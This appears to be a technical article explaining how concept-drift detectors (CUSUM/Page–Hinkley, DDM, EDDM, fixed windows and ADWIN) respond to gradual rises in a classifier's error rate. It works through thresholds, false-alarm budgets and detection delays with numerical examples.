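# Gradual drift that raises no alarm in shift detectors

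## What is gradual drift, and why does a shift detector need a threshold?

A shift detector is a rule that turns a stream of data into a running statistic and raises an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold. Engineers run detectors alongside deployed machine-learning models because a model reflects its training data, and the process that generates the data can change. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer noted in their 2023 survey, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, that most research on these changes deals with sudden ones. Gradual drift is a change in that process that happens over many steps, and it can become large before a detector raises an alarm.

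If a classifier's error rate starts at 10% and climbs by 0.00001 per prediction, it reaches 50% after 40,000 predictions, which for a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss. By then the classifier has made about 8,000 more mistakes than it would have made at the old rate. If we split those predictions into 80 stretches of 500, the true error rate rises by only half a percentage point from one stretch to the next, or two and a half extra mistakes. Chance alone typically makes the measured rates of two neighbouring stretches differ by about 1.9 points. Someone who compares each stretch only with the one before it will therefore usually find nothing unusual in any of the 79 comparisons, even though the error rate is near 10% in the first stretch and near 50% in the last.

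### Streams, concepts and kinds of drift

A data stream is a sequence of observations with no fixed end. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) treats each observation as an input X with a label y, and defines the "concept" at time t as their joint distribution. Concept drift is a change in that distribution, and its width is the number of steps between its start and end. The classifier's drift has a width of 40,000 steps.

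The joint distribution is the product of two parts: how often each input occurs, P(X), and how the label depends on the input, P(y|X). Either can change. The usual name for a change in the inputs alone is "virtual drift", and for a change in the input-output relation "real drift". Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give everyday cases of both. A weather model trained on autumn data meets virtual drift when winter comes: the rules of the weather are the same, but the model has seen few such days. A diagnostic model meets real drift when a new strain of an illness appears and the same symptoms come to indicate something else. (The names are not settled. The overview *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) has a table of rival terms, "conditional shift" and "population drift" among them.)

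Neither kind of shift has to reduce a model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, construct a case in which a model still separates two classes well after one of them falls from 70% of the data to 30%. They call such shifts benign and argue that a detector should raise an alarm only when there is a real loss of performance. The 10%-to-50% example is harmful by construction, but its cause could be changed inputs, a changed relation, or the effects of the classifier's own decisions on the people it classifies.

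Drifts also differ in how they unfold. For Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, a market crash is abrupt drift, while a recession, in which values slide over a long period, is extended drift. Within the slow kind, the literature uses "gradual" and "incremental" in conflicting ways:

| Source | "Gradual" | "Incremental" |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | The distribution never moves by more than a set amount within any period of a set length | Every moment takes the distribution further from the old concept and closer to the new one |
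| Cerqueira and colleagues; Hinder and colleagues | Old and new concepts coexist, and examples come from both in changing proportions | One concept changes smoothly |
| Khan and Sadaoui | A mixture of old and new in which the new comes to predominate | A slow replacement through intermediate concepts, with no clear boundary |

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) follows the usage in the second row. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) note the confusion and cite Hinder for the use of "incremental" to mean mixing, which is the reverse of the 2023 survey's usage. Khan and Sadaoui add that some researchers treat incremental drift as a variant of gradual drift, and that its intermediate steps may not be statistically significant.

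The dispute matters little for a monitor that tracks only errors. Suppose each example comes independently from either an old concept, on which the classifier errs 10% of the time, or a new one, on which it errs 50% of the time, and the share of new examples rises steadily from zero to one. The chance of an error on the next prediction then rises steadily from 10% to 50%. A single concept that worsens smoothly gives the same chances, and so statistically the same stream of errors. The broad sense of "gradual drift", which covers both patterns, therefore fits error monitoring best. The running example also meets Webb and colleagues' definition if the difference in error rates is used as their distance between distributions, because the error rate changes by only half a percentage point over any 500 predictions.

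Webb and colleagues also distinguish drift magnitude from drift rate. Drift magnitude is the distance between the distributions at the start and at the end. Drift rate is the speed of change at a given moment; for a monitored mean such as an error rate, it is the change per step, r. A jump of 40 points overnight and a climb of 40 points over 40,000 predictions have the same magnitude but different rates, and the result of comparing neighbouring stretches of data depends on the rate.

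### The parts of a detector

Surveys usually divide a detector into four stages, which *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists as data retrieval, data modelling, calculation of a test statistic and a hypothesis test. For slow drift, we only need to know what the detector measures, what it compares the measurement with, and how large a difference triggers the alarm.

Detectors often monitor the model's errors. Nobody can observe the input-output relation directly, as Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle point out in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), so a detector has to infer a change in it from how well some model performs. Errors are also what the user cares about. But measuring them requires true labels, which can arrive late or never. Pullu and colleagues at the Turkish e-commerce company Trendyol mention return notices after an order as one such sparse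 signal.

Without labels, a detector can monitor the inputs. Hinder and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the inputs to a single score. One is to train a network to compress and reconstruct normal data, then watch for a rise in reconstruction error. Another is to compute an anomaly score for each input. A third is to fit a density model, which assigns each observation a likelihood, and watch for a fall in the average likelihood. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, applies a related idea to simulated robots with slow sensor damage, such as a camera that fogs over. The detector monitors the prediction error of a world model, a network that forecasts the robot's next observation. Khan and Sadaoui note that error monitors can miss changes that do not yet affect performance, and that input monitors are more prone to false alarms.

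A shift detector compares new data with a reference, which is either past data or a fixed value. The reference can stay the same, like the error rate measured before deployment, or advance with the stream, like the 500 predictions before the latest 500.

A shift detector needs a threshold to decide whether the difference it measures is large enough to raise an alarm. In the notation of *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025), the detector raises an alarm at time t if the statistic S<sub>t</sub> exceeds the threshold θ. Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the change to the alarm. A lower θ shortens the delay but produces more false alarms, and a higher θ does the opposite.

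For gradual drift the word "start" needs watching. Cerqueira and colleagues let the permitted delay run from the end of a drift, so that an alarm at any time during the transition counts as a correct detection. Under that rule an alarm at prediction 39,999 of the running example would be in good time, with nearly all of the 8,000 extra mistakes already made. (Their separate measure of detection time does count from the start.)

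### Why the threshold cannot be zero

Suppose that nothing has changed and the classifier still errs 10% of the time. A stretch of 500 predictions will contain 50 errors on average, but about one stretch in three will contain fewer than 44 or more than 56. A detector with a threshold of zero would raise an alarm whenever the latest stretch had more errors than the one before, which would happen in nearly half of all comparisons.

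So the operator has to decide how many false alarms are tolerable (the false-alarm budget) and set the threshold to match. For example, a detector might require the error rate to rise by three standard errors, where one standard error is the typical chance difference between two stretches of predictions at the current error rate. At a 10% error rate, this means a rise of 5.7 percentage points. False alarms then occur in about one comparison in 740, or once in roughly 370,000 predictions.

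Once the drift begins, the half-point rise per stretch raises the chance of an alarm at the next comparison from about one in 740 to about one in 320. That chance then falls as the error rate climbs, because an error rate near 50% is noisier than one near 10%. All 79 comparisons pass without an alarm about four times in five.

Longer stretches would make this drift easier to detect. With 5,000 predictions in each, the true rate rises by five points from one stretch to the next, while chance variation is only 0.6 points. But a detector that waits for 5,000 predictions reacts late to a sudden failure, and a drift a hundred times slower would still be too small to distinguish from chance.

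The survey by Hinder and colleagues explains that a test needs more data to detect a shift in the mean that is small relative to the noise, and the amount needed grows without limit as the shift shrinks. No detector can guarantee finding every drift, so designers control false alarms instead. The survey accepts the resulting misses partly because the effect of very mild drifts "is usually less severe". That is reasonable for a small change that stays small, but the small changes in a steady drift add up.

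Testing repeatedly requires an even higher threshold. In *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, Song (2026) simulated sequences of 120 observations and set thresholds that gave a false alarm about 5% of the time when testing for a change only at the middle point. When Song applied the same thresholds to the largest value over all 73 candidate points, the false-alarm rate rose to between 30% and 51%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found the same problem in a live stream. The error rate of a standard confidence bound set at 10% stayed within that level when they checked the bound once, but soon exceeded it when they checked after every new observation.

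### Two ways to set the budget

The older false-alarm budget sets a minimum mean time between false alarms. Statisticians call the expected time to the first false alarm the average run length. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how he used it to state the detection problem as finding, among all rules whose average run length is at least γ, the one with the smallest worst-case expected delay. This budget allows any number of false alarms, as long as they are rare. In Song's example, a series of independent tests each has a false-alarm probability of 1/γ, so the mean wait for a false alarm is exactly γ, and one is certain to occur eventually.

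*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) points out that a procedure may raise an alarm early with substantial probability and still have a large average run length, if it runs long enough the rest of the time. For example, a rule could toss a coin at the first step, raise an alarm on heads, and otherwise stay silent for two million steps. Its average run length would be about a million steps.

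The stricter budget, which Podkopaev and Ramdas use, is a lifetime probability: the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the stream, must not exceed some α. It suits a monitor whose alarm triggers something disruptive, such as taking a model out of service, but it makes late changes harder to detect. One simple way to meet it is to divide α among all future tests, with shares that shrink so that their total stays finite. Under a division that Podkopaev and Ramdas examine, with α at 10%, the first test may have about a 6% chance of a false alarm, while the 79th may have about one in 100,000. For the comparison of stretches above, that raises the threshold from roughly 1.5 standard errors to 4.3, and the threshold is strictest when the drift has gone furthest. Podkopaev and Ramdas present this division as wasteful. Their own method accumulates evidence across the whole stream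 and gets tighter bounds from the same budget. Song still considers it an open question how long late changes take to detect under a lifetime budget.

### Lately, or since the start?

Comparing new data with a moving reference shows whether anything has changed lately, while comparing it with a fixed reference shows how far the data has moved from the start. Pullu and colleagues used a moving reference on small synthetic streams and a fixed one on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol.

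After a sudden jump from 10% to 50%, both comparisons show the whole 40-point gap in the first full stretch. The moving comparison then loses the gap because, as Song observes, the true difference between the reference and the current window is zero once both contain only data from after the change. A detector that has kept no earlier evidence may then miss the change for good.

A steady drift has no sudden jump to detect. If predictions are grouped into stretches of 500, the true gap between neighbouring stretches is half a point throughout the drift. But the gap between the first stretch and the latest is 9.5 points after 10,000 predictions and 39.5 points after 40,000.

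A moving reference can still be reasonable, because many streams change with the seasons or with ordinary growth, and a fixed reference can keep an alarm going over a known and accepted change. Podkopaev and Ramdas address part of this problem with a monitor that compares the average error since deployment with the original error rate plus a tolerance, which is the increase the user has declared acceptable. But when the error rate rises gradually, the average since deployment lags behind the current rate. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the running example's true average reaches the 15% limit after 10,000 predictions, when the current error rate is already 20%. The alarm comes even later, because the monitor needs enough data to rule out chance.

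## How do Page–Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN decide that something has changed?

Page–Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN can all monitor a stream that records a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one. They differ in how they combine those numbers and in what they compare the result with. A sudden change shows these differences most clearly, so this section uses the example of a classifier that makes 10,000 predictions at an error rate of 10% before the rate jumps to 20% and stays there. After the jump, every ten predictions include on average one excess error, meaning one more than expected at the old rate. A detection delay of 500 predictions therefore leads to about 50 excess errors. The delays below are based on the stream's average behavior and ignore chance variation unless stated otherwise.

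### CUSUM and the Page–Hinkley test

The oldest of these methods comes from industrial quality control. Earlier control charts judged each new measurement on its own, which, as University of the Aegean's *SPC slides 7* explain, works for large sudden shifts but throws away the evidence in recent history. The statistician E. S. Page's 1954 paper *Continuous Inspection Schemes* introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until the total is too large to put down to chance. For a stream of errors the rule is:

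S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − b − d)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is 1 if prediction t is wrong and 0 if it is right, b is the baseline error rate, and d is a tolerance for small rises. The detector raises an alarm when S<sub>t</sub> exceeds a threshold θ.

With a baseline of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.005 and a threshold of 50, each error adds 0.895 to S and each correct prediction subtracts 0.105, though S never goes below zero. While the error rate stays at 10%, S loses 0.005 per prediction on average and keeps falling back to zero. After the jump to 20%, it gains an average of 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095 per prediction, so it reaches 50 after about 526 predictions. Chance typically moves the actual delay by about 100 predictions in either direction.

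Without the floor at zero, the total would fall by an average of 0.005 per prediction during the stable period and stand at about −50 when the jump came. It would then have to climb back to zero first, which would double the delay.

The threshold is the number of errors, beyond what the baseline and the tolerance allow, that can accumulate before an alarm. A jump to 12% instead of 20% adds only 0.015 per prediction to S and takes about 3,300 predictions to detect, but by then there have been about 67 excess errors, not many more than the 53 for the larger jump. A rise of half a percentage point or less is within the tolerance, so S has no upward trend.

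MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter built around an open-source toolkit for data streams, advises setting the tolerance to half the change to be detected and gives 3 to 5 standard deviations of a single observation as a typical threshold. For the jump, the advised tolerance is 0.05, which works well, but the suggested threshold is too low. Even five standard deviations come to only 1.5, and two errors within three predictions are enough to exceed that. This happens about once every 60 predictions when nothing has changed.

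With a tolerance of 0.05 and a threshold of 11, the delay is about 220 predictions, less than half of the 526 above. Both pairs of settings give about the same false alarm rate, very roughly one in 400,000 predictions. But the faster detector's statistic does not trend upward for rises smaller than five percentage points. The Aegean slides describe CUSUM as optimal for a shift of a given size, and the user must choose that size in advance.

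The Page–Hinkley test, named partly after D. V. Hinkley, who published a paper on cumulative sum tests in 1971, is the same calculation in another form. It keeps a running total of x − b − d, which can fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds its lowest value so far by more than θ. With a fixed baseline, the difference between the total and its lowest value equals S, because S is zero whenever the total reaches a new low. Menelaus, a Python library that cites Hinkley's paper, uses this form.

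### A baseline that moves with the data

In the formula above, b is a fixed reference, but much commonly used software replaces it with the mean of all errors since the last reset. *Page-Hinkley Test for Change Detection*, the code in the R package datadriftR, does this, and so does Menelaus. The documentation on R-universe, a site for R packages, describes the same choice in MOA's CUSUM detector. Using the mean is convenient because nobody has to know the normal error rate in advance. However, errors made after a change enter the baseline and make later errors look more normal, which is a form of test-time contamination.

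If the jump comes after 10,000 stable predictions, the baseline rises only from 10% to 10.5% by the time of the alarm, and the delay grows from 526 predictions to about 540. When the jump comes after only 100 stable predictions, the baseline reaches 15% within 100 predictions of the jump and 19.5% within 1,900. At that point the baseline plus the tolerance equals the new error rate, and S stops rising. It has gained only about 20 of the 50 needed for an alarm, so an alarm would require an unusual run of errors. For S to reach 50 on average, the jump has to come after at least about 240 stable predictions.

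The datadriftR code and *PageHinkley* in CapyMOA, a Python interface to MOA, also multiply the old S by 0.9999 by default before adding each new term. When S is near 50, this forgetting factor removes 0.005 per prediction, as much as the tolerance does. Together with the moving baseline, it brings the delay to about 560 predictions if S starts at zero. In practice S rarely starts at zero, because chance runs of errors keep it at around 7 on average, which shortens the typical delay to about 480. So 530 is a fair round figure for the rule, but an actual run of the software could easily take more or fewer predictions.

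Other implementations differ far more than this. Menelaus uses a default tolerance of 0.01 and multiplies its default threshold of 20 by the running mean. At a 10% error rate, the effective threshold is therefore 2, which three errors within nine predictions exceed. (The Menelaus documentation also cites advice to set the threshold at 1% of a suitable window size.) Two detectors with the same name thus have default thresholds of 50 and 2 on this stream, so a result for "Page–Hinkley" means little without the settings.

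After an alarm, the datadriftR code resets S, the running mean and the sample count. The next baseline comes entirely from data after the jump, so 20% becomes the normal error rate.

### DDM and the lowest error rate so far

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), started from a different expectation. A model that keeps learning from a stable source should make fewer errors as it sees more examples, so a significant rise in its error rate suggests that the source has changed. Their Drift Detection Method, or DDM, works as follows after each prediction i:

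1. Compute p, the share of wrong predictions since the last reset, and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
2. If p + s is lower than ever before, store the two values as p<sub>min</sub> and s<sub>min</sub>.
3. If p + s reaches p<sub>min</sub> + 2s<sub>min</sub>, issue a warning and begin to store the incoming examples.
4. If p + s reaches p<sub>min</sub> + 3s<sub>min</sub>, raise an alarm, train a new model on the examples since the warning, and start the statistics afresh.

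If the error rate rises to the warning level and then falls again, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model. The version in the Python library scikit-multiflow (*skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*) requires at least 30 examples before it can detect a change, because a single error changes the error rate a lot when there are few examples.

The warning gives an estimate of where the new data begin. This is useful because, by the time an alarm comes, the latest examples are a mixture of old and new, and a model trained on all of them would learn partly outdated patterns.

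In the jump example, p is 0.1 and s is 0.003 after 10,000 stable predictions, so the alarm level is 0.1 + 3 × 0.003 = 0.109. The current s counts towards reaching that level. The error rate p therefore has to rise by only about two standard deviations, to 0.106, although the rule has a 3 in it. But p is an average over everything since the last reset, and the 10,000 old predictions dilute the new ones. After n predictions at the new rate it stands at:

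p = 0.1 + 0.1 × n / (10,000 + n)

The warning comes after about 310 predictions and the alarm after about 640. The new model has some 330 examples to learn from.

DDM detects a change more slowly after a longer stable period. The same jump takes about 240 predictions to detect after 1,000 stable ones, and about 1,900 after 100,000. The band of three standard deviations narrows only with the square root of the number of predictions, while the dilution grows in direct proportion to that number. MOA describes this slowness as the method's drawback, and adds that in a slow change the number of examples stored after a warning may become large.

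The stored minimum also makes the delay depend on chance. Suppose the error rate was 9.4% after the first 2,500 predictions, one standard deviation below its true value, and then settled at 10%. The stored minimum would still date from that point, when s was nearly twice as large as it is at 10,000. The larger s would put the alarm level at 0.1115 instead of 0.109, despite the lower error rate, and the delay would be about 930 predictions.

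Gama and colleagues describe the warning and alarm levels as 95% and 99% confidence. But DDM repeats the test after every prediction and compares each result with the best one so far, so those percentages can't be used to set a false-alarm rate. As evidence that false alarms are not a problem, they report that DDM never detected drift in census data from a single point in time. This is encouraging, but it covers only one dataset and one type of model.

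The paper also tested the method on eight artificial datasets, one of which, CIRCLES, is labelled "gradual". Its class boundary is a circle that takes four positions and sizes, each for 1,000 examples, so the drift consists of three moderate jumps. Results on CIRCLES are therefore little evidence of how the method handles a boundary that moves slightly with every example.

### EDDM and the distance between errors

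Two years later, Manuel Baena-García and colleagues proposed the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM). According to scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM*, it aims to improve the detection of gradual drift while still performing well on abrupt drift. EDDM counts the predictions between one error and the next. Errors should get further apart while a model is improving, so Baena-García and colleagues expected a shrinking distance to be an early sign that something was wrong.

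The detector computes the average distance between errors plus two standard deviations of that distance, and stores the highest value this sum has reached. It issues a warning when the current sum falls below 95% of that maximum and an alarm when it falls below 90%.

The average distance between errors adds almost nothing by itself, because it is the reciprocal of the error rate, which DDM already uses. If a classifier has made 1,000 errors in 10,000 predictions, the average distance is ten. What EDDM adds is the spread of the distances and a different form of threshold. DDM requires a rise of a certain number of standard deviations, which is a large relative rise when there is little data, whereas EDDM requires a fall of a tenth however much data it has.

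In the jump example, EDDM is faster than DDM after a short stable period and slower after a long one. At a 10% error rate the average distance is 10 and its standard deviation about 9.5, so the monitored sum is about 29. At 20% the two figures are 5 and 4.5. If the jump comes after 1,000 stable predictions, the monitored sum falls by a tenth within about 190 predictions, sooner than DDM's 240. After 10,000 stable predictions, EDDM needs about 1,860, nearly three times as long as DDM. Its delay grows in proportion to the length of the stable period, because every old distance stays in the average.

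The fixed threshold of a tenth also gives little protection against noise. After the first 30 errors, chance alone moves the monitored sum by about a fifth of its value. An early stretch with unusually long distances between errors can set a high record, and a return to normal is then enough to trigger an alarm. Khan and Sadaoui describe EDDM as sensitive to noise and prone to false positives. They prefer it to DDM for gradual changes at a moderate pace and recommend DDM for sudden ones.

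### Two windows of fixed length

DDM and EDDM keep old predictions in the average until an alarm, which dilutes the effect of recent ones. A fixed-length window avoids this by dropping older predictions. The simplest version compares two adjacent windows, for example the latest 500 predictions and the 500 before them, and moves both forward one step after each prediction.

With a threshold of three standard errors, this detector reaches its alarm level about 320 predictions after the jump. By then nearly two thirds of the newer window comes from after the jump, and the newer window's error rate is about 6.4 points above the older window's. The gap peaks at ten points after 500 predictions, then shrinks as the older window also fills with post-jump data. It falls below the threshold again at about the 650th prediction and is gone after 1,000, so the detector can detect the jump only during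 a span of about 330 predictions.

Whether that opportunity exists depends on the window length. With windows of 100, three standard errors are 15 points at these error rates, so the gap stays below that threshold even at its peak of ten points.

Moving the windows at every step also raises the false-alarm rate. Comparing separate stretches every 500 predictions gave one false alarm in roughly 370,000 predictions, while applying the same threshold after every prediction gives about one in 30,000. The operator would have to raise the threshold to just under four standard errors to restore the original rate, and the alarm for the jump would then come after about 420 predictions.

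MOA describes a variant in which the older window stays fixed as a reference while the newer one slides. When the detector raises an alarm, the current window becomes the next reference. The gap stays at ten points until the reference is replaced, so the detector has unlimited time to find the jump. The user still has to choose both window lengths without knowing how large or how sudden the next change will be.

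### ADWIN and every possible split

Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà designed ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, in 2007 to remove that choice. ADWIN keeps one window that grows with each prediction for as long as the data in it look alike. After a new prediction arrives, the detector proceeds like this:

1. Add the prediction to the window, which now has length W.
2. Split the window into an older part of length n<sub>0</sub> and a newer part of length n<sub>1</sub>, and compare their averages.
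3. Repeat this for every available split.
4. If the averages differ by more than a cut threshold ε at any split, drop the oldest data and report a change.

The cut threshold depends on the lengths of the two parts and on a confidence setting δ, which is 0.002 by default in CapyMOA's *ADWIN Drift Detector*. In its rigorous form it is:

ε = √( ln(4W/δ) / (2m) ), where m = 1 / (1/n<sub>0</sub> + 1/n<sub>1</sub>)

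The value of m is close to the length of the shorter part, so the fewer predictions that part contains, the larger the difference must be to count as a change. The W inside the logarithm raises the threshold to account for testing many splits. The formula is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray from its true value and holds for any data between 0 and 1 and any sample size.

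Bifet and Gavaldà proved that if the true mean has been constant throughout the window, ADWIN drops data at a given step with probability at most δ. They also proved that if the true means of the two parts of some split differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ.

The limit on false alarms applies to each step separately, so with δ at 0.002 it allows up to 20 expected false alarms in 10,000 predictions. The true number is much lower because, according to MOA, Hoeffding's bound is loose, but this looseness also delays detection. In the jump example, the observed difference of ten points exceeds ε after about 920 predictions. Detection is guaranteed only after about 5,300, because the guarantee requires a difference of 2ε.

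A less cautious threshold takes account of how much the data actually vary:

ε = √( 2v ln(2/δ′) / m ) + 2 ln(2/δ′) / (3m)

Here v is the variance of the predictions' outcomes in the window, about 0.09 in the example, whereas Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for a variance of up to 0.25. This threshold relies on a normal approximation. According to MOA, such tests may be better in practice, since they react faster for the same false-alarm rate. The usual code sets δ′ to δ divided by the logarithm of W, which is a much smaller correction for multiple tests than dividing by W. After 285 predictions at the new error rate, the threshold has fallen to ten points and ADWIN reports the change.

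The way ADWIN stores its window justifies the smaller correction. The detector keeps the latest predictions nearly one by one and combines older ones into buckets, which hold only totals and double in size with age. A window of 10,000 predictions needs a few dozen buckets, and ADWIN tests only the splits between them. Time and memory grow with the logarithm of the window length, which is more than CUSUM needs but manageable. Some implementations also save time by running the tests only once every few dozen predictions.

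When a test finds a difference, ADWIN usually drops only the oldest bucket, even if the split that triggered the alarm lies much later. It repeats the tests as new predictions arrive and drops more buckets until the tests find no difference within the window. After the jump, this removes most of the data from the 10% period. The window's average moves close to 20%, so it also serves as an up-to-date estimate of the error rate. MOA describes the window as the longest stretch of recent data that is statistically consistent with no change in the average. Once the older buckets are gone, ADWIN has no record that the error rate used to be 10%.

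The table shows what each detector compares new data with and when that reference disappears. The delays are for the jump from 10% to 20%. They are not a ranking, because the detectors' settings allow different numbers of false alarms.

| Detector | Reference | When the detector discards it | Delay for the jump (predictions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with a fixed baseline | An error rate set in advance | Never, unless an operator changes it | About 530 |
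| Page–Hinkley in common software (threshold 50) | The mean of all errors since the last reset, updated with every prediction | At an alarm | About 480 to 560 |
| DDM | The lowest p + s since the last reset | When a lower value occurs, or at an alarm | About 640 |
| EDDM | The highest value of the average distance between errors plus two standard deviations | When a higher value occurs, or at an alarm | About 1,860 |
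| Two adjacent windows of 500 | The 500 predictions before the latest 500 | Continuously, one prediction at a time | About 320 |
| Fixed reference window and sliding window, 500 each | A stored block of 500 predictions | At an alarm, when the latest 500 replace it | About 320 |
| ADWIN (normal approximation) | The older part of the window, at every split tested | Oldest bucket first, whenever the two parts of any split differ by more than the cut threshold | About 285 |

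## How slow must a drift be to raise no alarm, and how much error builds up meanwhile?

Industrial statisticians studied how detectors respond to steady drift long before machine-learning engineers did. In *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, Bissell (1984) observed that run lengths were well documented for step changes, but that real processes often go wrong gradually. The paper evaluated run lengths under a linear trend. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) compared several charts in the same way, including CUSUM.

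The same calculation works for the detectors in the last section. Suppose the classifier makes 10,000 predictions at an error rate of 10%, and the rate then climbs by r = 0.00001 per prediction. The delays below are calculated from each detector's rule, not measured in experiments, and again assume that the stream follows its average exactly. On a real stream, chance moves the alarm by hundreds of predictions. The alarm often comes early, because several errors close together can push a statistic over the threshold when its average is still slightly short of it.

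### Two adjacent windows

Take two adjacent windows of length W, both inside the drift. Each prediction in the newer window comes W steps after its counterpart in the older one, so its error rate is higher by rW. The expected difference between the windows is therefore exactly rW, however long the drift has lasted. The noise in that difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2/W), where σ is the standard deviation of a single prediction's outcome. With a threshold of k standard errors, the average difference reaches the threshold only if

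r ≥ √2 · kσ / W<sup>1.5</sup>

With W = 1,000 and k = 4, the expected difference stays at 0.01, while the threshold starts near 0.054 and grows with the noise. For the expected difference to reach the threshold, the drift would have to be more than five times as fast, covering its 40 points in about 7,400 predictions instead of 40,000.

The test can still raise an alarm by chance, about once every 1.4 million predictions in a stable stream. The drift makes an alarm more likely because it raises the average difference, by three quarters of a standard error at first and by less later. Even so, the error rate rises from 10% to 50% without an alarm about five times in six.

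Longer windows help because the slowest detectable rate of drift is proportional to 1/W<sup>1.5</sup>. Windows of a little over 3,000 would be enough to detect this drift, and a drift ten times slower would need windows 4.6 times as long. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) gives the general rule that slow drift requires larger windows. But for any W, the test will miss drifts below some rate, however long they last.

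If the older window stays fixed, the difference between the windows is r(n − W/2) after n predictions of drift, so it keeps growing as long as the drift continues. With two windows of 1,000, it reaches four standard errors after about 6,500 predictions, when the error rate is 16.5%.

### Page–Hinkley and the price of a tolerance

With a fixed baseline, the error rate takes d/r predictions to climb through CUSUM's tolerance d, and the statistic S has no upward trend until then. Afterwards S gains slightly more with each prediction. Its average path is a parabola, rm²/2 after m further predictions, so it reaches the threshold θ after

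n = d/r + √(2θ/r)

With the last section's tolerance of 0.005 and threshold of 50, that is 500 + 3,160, or about 3,700 predictions. By then the error rate is 13.7%, and the classifier has made 67 excess errors.

The other pair of settings in the last section, a tolerance of 0.05 and a threshold of 11, detected the jump from 10% to 20% more than twice as fast at about the same false-alarm rate, but it is slower to detect the gradual rise. The error rate takes 5,000 predictions to rise by the tolerance, and the average path of the CUSUM sum takes another 1,480 to reach the threshold. Random variation would usually trigger the alarm at least a thousand predictions earlier, but this pair would still be slower. Tuning CUSUM on sudden failures therefore tends to make it worse at detecting gradual drift.

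Common software uses a moving baseline and a forgetting factor, which weaken the evidence of drift and increase the delay to about 4,100. The moving mean can fully catch up with a jump that comes early in the stream, but not with a steady rise. An average over the whole drift rises at most half as fast as the current error rate, so the gap between them keeps widening.

### DDM and EDDM

After n predictions of drift, the long-run average error rate that DDM monitors has risen by only

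r · n² / (2(10,000 + n))

After 4,300 predictions under drift, the true error rate is up by 4.3 points and the average by 0.65. That is just enough for an alarm, because an average of more than 14,000 predictions has little noise. The warning comes earlier, after about 2,900 predictions. DDM trains the new model on the 1,400 examples between the warning and the alarm, a period in which the old model's error rate climbs from 12.9% to 14.3%. The drift continues throughout that period, so the new model starts out slightly out of date.

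The length of the stable period affects the delay less for the slope than for the jump. Lengthening it from 10,000 to 100,000 predictions raises the delay on the slope from 4,300 to about 6,400 predictions, whereas the delay for the jump tripled. With the early lucky stretch from the last section, which left DDM with a higher alarm level, the delay on the slope would be about 5,200 predictions.

EDDM was designed for gradual drift but takes longer to detect it. Its statistic falls by the required tenth after about 6,400 predictions, when the error rate is 16.4%.

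### ADWIN

On a slope, ADWIN largely delivers the freedom from a preset window length that Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, aimed for. To find its delay, we can look for the split that shows the drift best. A very short newer part has the highest error rate but a lot of noise, while a newer part as long as the whole drift includes many early predictions that have hardly changed. The best compromise is the latest two thirds of the drift. If the stable period before it was long, the difference between the two parts is then about 2rn/3, and ADWIN's normal-approximation threshold is about √(3σ²L/n), where L is the logarithm ln(2/δ′) in that threshold. Setting them equal gives

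n = (27σ²L / 4r²)<sup>1/3</sup>

The delay therefore scales as r<sup>−2/3</sup>, so a drift 1,000 times slower takes about 100 times as long to detect. For the running example, L is about 9.2 and the formula gives a delay of 3,800 predictions. Allowing for a stable period of only 10,000 predictions and for the smaller terms in the threshold raises this to about 4,600. With the more cautious Hoeffding threshold, the delay would be about 7,700.

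CUSUM, DDM and ADWIN therefore raise an alarm after roughly 4,000 to 5,000 predictions, when the error rate is around 14%. The test with two adjacent windows would usually raise no alarm during the entire drift.

Once ADWIN has dropped enough old buckets for its window to lie wholly within the drift, the means of the window's two parts differ by only half the total rise across it, wherever the split falls. In an example from Gower-Winter and colleagues, the mean of a variable climbs from 0 to 10 over 100 steps. Splitting the window in the middle misleadingly suggests a change from 2.5 to 7.5. Moving the split towards one end represents that end better but the other worse, so no split recovers both ends.

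For ADWIN, the apparent change is rW/2, so the window settles at a length of about (32σ²L/r²)<sup>1/3</sup>. In the running example, this length is between 7,500 and 9,500 predictions and grows as the error rate gets noisier. The last data from the 10% period leave the window about 7,500 predictions into the drift, and from then on the window's average is about four percentage points below the current error rate. ADWIN continues to report changes, but each report shows only that recent predictions differ from slightly older ones.

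### The best possible delay

*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) derives a limit on how quickly any detector can catch a change that keeps developing after it begins. The monitor is given the distribution of the stable data and, in the simplest case, the path that the change will take. For each observation, it divides the likelihood if the drift has begun by the likelihood if nothing has changed. The logarithm of this ratio measures how strongly the observation favours drift, and the monitor adds these values up.

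Their theorem covers detectors whose mean time between false alarms is at least A. The worst-case expected delay of any such detector is at least the time the expected evidence takes to reach ln A, apart from terms that become negligible relative to that time as A grows.

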